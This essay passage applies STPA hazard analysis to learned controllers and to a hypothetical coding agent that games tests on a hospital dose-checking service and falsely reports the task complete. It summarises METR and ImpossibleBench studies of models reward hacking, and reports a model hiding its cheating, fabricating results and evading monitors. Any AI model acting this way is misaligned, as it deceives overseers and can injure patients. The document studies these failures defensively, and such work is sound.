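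Qi and colleagues rate DeepSTPA as comprehensive in identifying hazards and causes, and ordinary STPA as only partial, though they rate DeepSTPA as more time-consuming and difficult. They based these ratings on their own comparison of their analysis with another team's STPA of an emergency braking system in operation. Many of the additional hazards come from the development loops, which STAMP already allows. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence for including development in the analysis than for analysing individual layers.

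Another option is to leave the network uninterpreted and put a filter around it, like the program that enforces a minimum brake pressure. Engineers call this run-time assurance. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022) applied STPA to such a design in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System*. If people write the filter's rules, an analyst can examine them as an ordinary control algorithm. Senczyszyn and colleagues object that filters work for known hazards but are less effective against behaviour their designers didn't anticipate. This seems right, and it is a reason to combine the two methods. Test flights could reveal that the drone passes too close to trees, and engineers could then add a filter that keeps it 0.25 metres away.

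### Where the reward function goes

The analyses of the brakes, the drone and the insulin pump all discuss the reward function, an obvious place to look for a learned controller's goal. Qi and colleagues treat an incomplete reward function, such as one that rewards the main goal but neglects a secondary one, as the developer's unsafe control action, which places the error in the training loop.

The analysis also lists a fault inside the braking network that concerns rewards. The network is a deep Q-network, which estimates a Q-value for each available action, the total future reward to expect after taking it. It normally chooses the action with the highest estimate. The fault is a gap between the network's estimate and the true maximum Q-value.

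Suppose the reward function subtracts 100 points for a collision and 5 for hard braking, and hard braking always prevents a collision. If *p* is the probability of a collision after light braking, the two actions have these values:

*Q*(light) = −100*p*

*Q*(hard) = −5

The network should brake hard whenever *p* is above 0.05. Suppose *p* is 0.08, so light braking is worth −8, but the network estimates −4 and brakes lightly. It is acting as if the probability of a collision were 0.04, or as if a collision subtracted only 50 points. A Q-value combines a prediction with an evaluation, so the estimate alone doesn't show whether the network is wrong about the road or gives too little weight to collisions. Qi and colleagues have therefore found a fault in the learned control algorithm that involves something like a goal, but they haven't separated the goal from the process model.

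In response to their test flights, Senczyszyn and colleagues added training stages with increasing wind, each lasting 3 million time steps, and changed the reward function to penalise flying too close to obstacles. The first change suggests that the drone lacked experience of wind, and the second that its original training had given too little weight to keeping its distance from obstacles.

The flight paths give some support to both diagnoses. In a wind of 9 metres per second, some of the drone's responses were too weak and others too strong, which looks like a lack of skill. Passing too close to a tree in still air could result from a reward function that did little to discourage it. But Senczyszyn and colleagues give no results after retraining, so their study doesn't show whether either change worked. Training separate copies, each with only one of the changes, would be more informative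 than retraining one drone with both, because it could show which change was responsible for an improvement.

The analysts already assume a goal when they call the drone's control action "obstacle avoidance". A network like this outputs a flight command at every time step, and none of the commands is labelled that way. Anyone who calls a close pass weak avoidance assumes that the drone was trying to keep away from the tree. It may have been taking a short route to the target, with little in its training to make it keep a safe distance. The designers certainly assigned obstacle avoidance as a goal, and the analysts attribute it to the drone when they interpret its flight, but the tests don't show that the network represents it.

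Rismani and colleagues come closest to placing a goal in a learned control algorithm. They say that a reinforcement learning agent can be a controller whose process model is a map of its environment and whose control algorithm is a reward model that guides the insulin dose. This is accurate for an agent that predicts the results of several doses and uses the reward model to choose one, but not for an ordinary trained policy. Even if an agent with such a policy keeps learning during use, the reward may influence only later changes to the policy, not the current dose.

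Rismani and colleagues' guideline puts the goal in a different place. It lists Ashby's goal condition, which it describes as the controller's objective and constraints, among the things that a process model specifies. They therefore leave it unclear where the goal belongs, just as Leveson did with the thermostat's set point.

In the insulin study, the reward function appears in both the operating loop and the training loop. The analysts identified 17 unsafe control actions for the device in operation, such as setting too large a dose, and seven loss scenarios that could explain them, including a badly designed reward function. In a separate diagram of the design process, specifying the reward function is the developer's control action. A developer might reward a rapid fall in glucose even when this harms the patient's long-term health. The two entries are compatible because the developer's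 action in the training loop explains a flaw in the deployed agent.

None of the seven scenarios specifically covers an agent that learned the wrong goal from a good reward function. "Improper design and training of RL algorithm" is broad enough to include this, but an analyst who didn't already know about goal misgeneralisation probably wouldn't think of it. The category could also describe an agent that doses erratically.

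In these four studies, only Rismani and colleagues explicitly place a goal, the reward model, in a learned controller's control algorithm. They do this while describing how such an agent might work, and they didn't find the goal in a trained network. None of the four studies reports altering a network's internal state to see whether the network then pursued a different outcome.

For many purposes the analysts didn't need to do this. The drone's operator can avoid flying it in strong winds, the intelligence agency can check more unflagged conversations, and the developer of the insulin agent can revise its reward function. But a broad diagnosis may not show which repair will work. If the insulin agent's doses are too large because it underestimates how strongly the patient responds to insulin, data from that patient should help. The same data may not help if the agent's training favoured low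 glucose readings too strongly.

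## One unsafe action analysed under each classification

A coding agent is a better test of the four classifications than the imagined brake network, because researchers have measured how often coding agents take shortcuts. Suppose a software company supplies hospitals with a service that checks drug doses. A developer asks an agent built on a language model to make the service refuse any dose above a limit based on the patient's weight. The project has tests that run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with expected ones. The agent writes code that passes the tests without calculating the limit, reports that the task is complete and submits the code for release. The service then accepts an excessive dose for a patient whose weight doesn't appear in the tests.

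### The case in STPA form

The system is the dose-checking service, together with the developers and agents who maintain it. The hospitals and their staff belong to its environment.

- **Losses.** L-1: a patient is injured or dies. L-2: the company loses its customers' trust.
- **Hazard.** H-1: the service accepts doses above the patient's limit (L-1, L-2).
- **System-level constraint.** SC-1: the service must refuse doses above the patient's limit (H-1).
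- **Unsafe control action.** UCA-1: the coding agent provides the Submit command when the code does not enforce the dose limit (H-1).
- **Controller constraint.** C-1: the coding agent must not provide the Submit command when the code does not enforce the dose limit (UCA-1).

H-1 leads to an injury only if a doctor also prescribes too much and nobody at the hospital notices. "The agent cheats on its tests" would be wrong as a hazard because it describes a cause inside one component.

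In the control loop, the developer gives the agent a task and can stop it. The agent controls the code through commands to edit files, run tests and submit, and receives the files' contents and the test results as feedback. The agent's message that the task is complete goes to the developer, so it is feedback, and UCA-1 concerns the Submit command. If the developer had to approve every release, the false message would be inadequate feedback, and the approval would be the developer's own unsafe control action. Leveson and Thomas say that mistaking a control action for feedback usually has little effect on an analysis, because the analyst finds the same scenarios when examining feedback.

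UCA-1 doesn't mention cheating because an agent that had made an honest programming error would issue the same unsafe control action, and calling it cheating assumes something about what the agent knew. The agent had the task description and the code it had written, which together showed that the limit was missing, but the passing tests suggested that the limit was there. Thomas allows for such conflicts in his scenarios of unsafe controller behaviour.

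### Four loss scenarios

**Inadequate control algorithm.** The agent registers that the developer wants the dose limit and that the code does not enforce it. It provides the Submit command anyway (UCA-1), because the rule it learned in training favours passing tests over doing what the description requires. As a result, the service may accept excessive doses (H-1).

**False belief about what the user wants.** The agent notices that the code doesn't enforce the limit, but wrongly believes that the developer only wants the tests to pass, perhaps for a demonstration. It therefore submits the code (UCA-1), which leads to H-1. The scenario must also include a cause for the belief. The agent received a correct description but treated it as background to the tests, which could happen if tests defined success in most of its training tasks.

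**Unsafe or ambiguous instruction.** One test contradicts the description, because it passes only if the service accepts a dose above the limit. The developer tells the agent to pass every test and not to ask questions. The agent obeys and submits the code (UCA-1), which leads to H-1. The analyst would record a second unsafe control action, in which the developer provides an instruction to pass all tests when one of them contradicts the required behaviour.

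Under the classification **missing constraint in the training loop**, the controller at fault is the model's developer. The developer rewarded code for passing tests, and nothing required the developer to check whether the code also did what the task described. This training made the model more likely to take shortcuts, and the deployed agent takes one (UCA-1), which leads to H-1.

These scenarios can be true together. Bad rewards could have produced either the agent's rule or its false belief, and an ambiguous instruction could also have caused the belief. The evidence in the table can support or weaken each scenario separately.

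| Explanation | Evidence it predicts | Safety constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate control algorithm | Explaining what the developer wants changes little, and the agent rejects the same code when it reviews it for someone else | The agent must put the described behaviour before passing tests when they conflict |
| False belief about what the user wants | Correcting the belief stops the conduct, and the agent approves the same code when it reviews it | The agent must establish what the developer wants before it submits code that departs from the description |
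| Unsafe or ambiguous instruction | The conduct depends on the wording, and people who receive the same instruction do the same | The developer must not require all tests to pass when one contradicts the description |
| Missing constraint in the training loop | Training records show rewards for similar shortcuts, and models trained with repaired scoring take fewer | The model's developer must not reward code that passes tests without the described behaviour |

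### What o3 did when its instructions were clear

The closest published cases come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) focuses on OpenAI's o3 on tasks in software development and AI research. METR detected reward hacking in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, one of its two sets of tasks. Reward hacking was more than 43 times as common on the other set, RE-Bench, and o3 eventually did it in every run of one RE-Bench task. METR suggests that o3 may have been more inclined to look for a shortcut in RE-Bench because it could see the whole scoring program. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, and the software surrounding the model was different.

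After o3 had produced one such plan, METR asked it ten times whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. This fits the first scenario, but on some other tasks o3 reliably answered that its conduct did match the user's intentions, which fits the second. METR also thinks models may see some tasks, especially in cybersecurity, as a game in which unconventional solutions are part of the challenge. So the right classification may differ between two incidents involving the same model.

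To make clear what it wanted, METR then added different instructions to the prompt for one task and ran o3 20 times with each. Telling o3 to solve the task in the intended way, not to cheat or not to reward hack made almost no difference, and o3 still described a plan to reward hack in most runs. When METR presented the task as helping scientists whose research had real-world consequences, o3 described such a plan in 14 of 20 runs. METR admits that this framing was somewhat contrived, so o3 might behave differently if it believed the stakes were real.

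These results are evidence against a simple misunderstanding on that task. But 20 runs per prompt is a small sample, so METR's experiment could have missed a moderate effect. For example, if one instruction produced 16 plans to cheat and another produced 12, the difference could easily be due to chance.

Human testers provide some evidence about the third scenario. METR tried its tasks on people to make sure the instructions were clear, and paid them more for better scores, but it knows of only one person who took the kind of shortcut it saw in models. If the instructions had invited such shortcuts, more people would probably have taken them. The comparison isn't perfect, because people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting their clock late, and METR occasionally saw this happen.

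### Tests that contradict the description

In METR's tasks, an investigator has to decide whether a high score came from a clever solution or a shortcut. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids most of this difficulty by making honest success impossible. It takes programming tasks from two existing benchmarks and uses a language model to alter the tests so that they contradict the written description. In one version, a single test expects the wrong answer. In the other, a new test contradicts an existing one, so no consistent program can satisfy both. Any agent that passes must have departed from the description, so the pass rate measures how often agents cheat.

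The first benchmark, LiveCodeBench, supplied 103 short, self-contained problems, and the second, SWE-bench, supplied 349 repairs to real programs with many files. On the short problems with contradictory tests, Zhong and colleagues compared four prompts, all of which told the agent not to modify the tests. The loosest prompt told it to follow the description and pass all the tests. The second omitted the instruction to pass them. The third said that a correct program was more important than passing flawed tests, and the strictest told the agent to stop and explain any flaw it found. The table shows the cheating rates for two OpenAI models.

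| Tasks and conditions | GPT-5 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Short problems, two loosest prompts | Over 85% | Over 85% |
| Short problems, strictest prompt | 1% | 33% |
| Larger programs, strict prompt | 54% | 49% |
| Larger programs, strict prompt and an option to stop | 9% | 12% |

The loosest prompt is an example of the third scenario because it requires every test to pass, which no honest agent can achieve. The second prompt dropped that requirement, but both models still cheated on more than 85% of the short problems, so the requirement can't have been the main cause. However, the second prompt still left the agent to work out what to do about a contradiction.

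The fall to 1% for GPT-5 shows that wording can matter greatly, but it doesn't show which scenario is correct. In the earlier notation, *A*(*m*, *c*), the strictest prompt changes *c* by giving the agent a command, and may also change the process model *m* by correcting the agent's belief about what the developer wants. Even an agent that cares little about the description might obey an explicit order to stop. A better experiment would vary *m* and *c* separately. One group of agents would learn why the developer needs the dose limit but receive no new command, and another would receive the command without the reason. METR's high-stakes prompt comes close to the first condition, and o3 still planned to cheat in most runs.

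The two studies seem to disagree about whether instructions affect o3. One likely reason is that METR prohibited cheating in general terms, while the strictest prompt in *ImpossibleBench* described the exact conflict and gave the agent something else to do. The tasks also differed, so settling this would require testing both kinds of instruction on the same tasks.

Having another action available seems to matter. Zhong and colleagues tested an option to stop, which let the agent end the task by flagging an error for a person to examine. With this option, the rates for GPT-5 and o3 on the larger programs fell sharply, although the rate for Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model, changed much less. Thomas gives the lack of any other feasible action as one example of why a controller might make an unsafe decision. An analyst who looked only for a bad rule or a false belief inside the agent could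 miss this flaw in the control loop.

Strict wording was much less effective on the larger programs. Loosening it raised GPT-5's rate only from 54% to 66%, and Claude Opus 4.1's from 50% to 55%. It is hard to blame the instruction alone when GPT-5's rate was 54% under the strict prompt. The model may still have held a false belief, because a contradiction is easier to miss in a large program. In one run, Claude Opus 4.1 justified code that contradicted the description as preserving compatibility with older software. Zhong and colleagues couldn't tell whether it had invented this excuse or misunderstood the task.

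They also found that models cheated more often on tasks whose original versions were easier. Models may find fewer shortcuts on hard tasks, because finding one in a large program may require a good understanding of the code. The result is therefore not clear evidence against misunderstanding as the cause, even though misunderstanding should be more common on hard tasks.

### How far to trust the agent's own account

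When o3 answered METR's question, it could read its own plan and judge it as any other reader could. Its "no" shows that it could recognise the mismatch when asked, but it might not have made that judgement when it wrote the plan.

Suppose an investigator considers the first two scenarios equally likely. An agent with a bad rule would answer "no" nine times in ten, while an agent that had held a false belief would do so three times in ten, because the question makes it reconsider. One "no" then raises the probability of the first scenario to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3), or 75%. Ten such answers may be little stronger evidence than one, because they come from the same model reading the same plan. If they were independent, they would make the first scenario almost certain.

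A record of the agent's reasoning before it acts is more direct evidence. METR wrote a classifier for signs of reward hacking, and OpenAI ran it on 2,752 of METR's past queries to o3, including the model's private reasoning. OpenAI then gave METR the 15 highest-scoring cases and 10 random others. METR found that the reasoning in the flagged cases closely matched the strategies o3 had described in its visible output, so those strategies are unlikely to have been accidental. However, a plan to exploit a scoring program doesn't necessarily include a judgement about whether the user would object.

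An investigator could also use a second task, as with the turn-off speed in the brake example. A fresh copy of the coding agent could review the dose-checking code as if another programmer had written it. If the copy rejected the code because the limit was missing, the model could evidently work out what the developer wanted, but this wouldn't show that the first agent had used that knowledge when it chose to submit. If the copy approved the code, it would be more plausible that the first agent held the false belief.

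Some incidents remain ambiguous even with a full transcript. METR left one task out of its list because models had used operations that the instructions prohibited, and it couldn't tell whether they had learned to do this for a higher score or had forgotten the instruction. In STPA terms, a forgotten instruction is information that the controller received but ignored, which the *Handbook* lists under an inadequate process model.

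### GPT-5.6 Sol and later measurements

A year later, cheating had become common enough to undermine one of METR's main measurements, the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR (2026) detected cheating more often in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had run in the same way. METR counted a run as cheating if the model exploited bugs in the test environment or used strategies that the task prohibited.

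When METR counted cheating attempts as failures, as it normally does, it estimated a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes raised the estimate to over 270 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with a much wider interval of 13 to 11,400 hours because several of the longest tasks had no data left. METR considers none of these figures robust.

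The usual rule is consistent with UCA-1, under which submitting code without the required behaviour is unsafe whatever the reason. But a failed score doesn't show whether the model was unable to do the task or took a shortcut when it could have done it. A high rate of cheating also doesn't point to any one of the four scenarios, since METR believes its prompts and the exact wording of its tasks can affect the rate.

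Concealment would be better evidence, because an agent that believed its developer only wanted passing tests would have no reason to hide how it had passed them. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the model extracted hidden solutions and then tried to hide that it had done so. METR's post lists cheating and concealing misbehaviour among the tendencies METR noted from its own observations and from incidents OpenAI described, but it doesn't connect the concealment to particular test runs. One of OpenAI's incidents involved an attempt to make another copy of the model hide evidence of misalignment. R&D World quotes OpenAI's documentation, in which OpenAI acknowledges "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results". Together these accounts make an innocent misunderstanding less plausible for some of the model's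 conduct, but an investigator would still need the record of the particular incident.

METR's next major update appeared in November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new tasks include much longer ones and some that require judgement. In one of these, models designed new evaluations for AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the results and considered none of them useful.

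When a human reviewer scores the work, the agent can't pass by exploiting an automatic test, but it may still learn to persuade the reviewer. METR warned in 2025 that training could reward a model for convincing a judge instead of following the user's intentions. The loss scenarios would be much the same, with the reviewer's approval in place of the test results.

### Where the remedy depends on the classification

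For the dose-checking service, the false belief is the easiest cause to fix. The developer can explain what the limit is for and say that the description takes priority over the tests. If the agent already knows this and its learned rule is at fault, the explanation may have as little effect as METR's instructions did. The company would then need a different model, or its supplier would have to retrain the current one.

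If the instruction was at fault, the company should correct the contradictory test and stop demanding that every test pass. Replacing the model might not help, because a new one would receive the same impossible request.

Only the model's developer can repair the training loop. METR advises using a monitor to find shortcuts and then repairing the scoring program that allowed them. Penalising the model whenever the monitor catches it cheating seems simpler and discourages cheating to some extent, but it also rewards the model for cheating in ways the monitor misses. For this reason, METR wrote in 2026 that it might become more worried about future models if they showed far fewer visible faults.

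A wrong classification can be hard to notice. Suppose the company blames its instructions, adopts a strict prompt and tests it on short problems. If its agent behaves like GPT-5, it will almost stop cheating on those problems, and the company may conclude that it has solved the problem. But with the same kind of prompt, GPT-5 still cheated on more than half of the impossible tasks in larger programs.

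Some safeguards work under all four explanations because they enforce C-1 from outside the agent. A pharmacist could write new cases that the agent never sees, and the release system could reject code that fails them. If the agent's code handles only the patients in the original tests, a single excessive dose for a new patient would reveal this. The same check could also catch an unintentional programming error. Zhong and colleagues found that hiding the tests reduced cheating almost to zero, though the agents also solved fewer ordinary tasks. When agents could read the tests but not change them, their performance on ordinary tasks recovered, but some cheating remained. The company needs the hidden cases only for the final check, so it could leave the original tests visible while the agent works.

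The company could add a second language model to watch for cheating, but shouldn't rely on it alone. The monitors that Zhong and colleagues tried caught 86 to 89% of the cheating on short problems but only 42 to 65% on larger programs. When GPT-5 had the option to stop, it cheated on 9% of the impossible tasks in larger programs. If the best monitor caught 65% of those cases too, GPT-5 would still cheat undetected on about 3% of the impossible tasks, compared with about 19% without the option to stop.

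Leveson and Thomas also recommend constraints for when prevention fails. Here, one such constraint would be that if the service accepts a dose above the patient's limit, the company must detect this and warn the hospital before anyone gives the drug. The company can write this constraint without knowing why the agent submitted the code.
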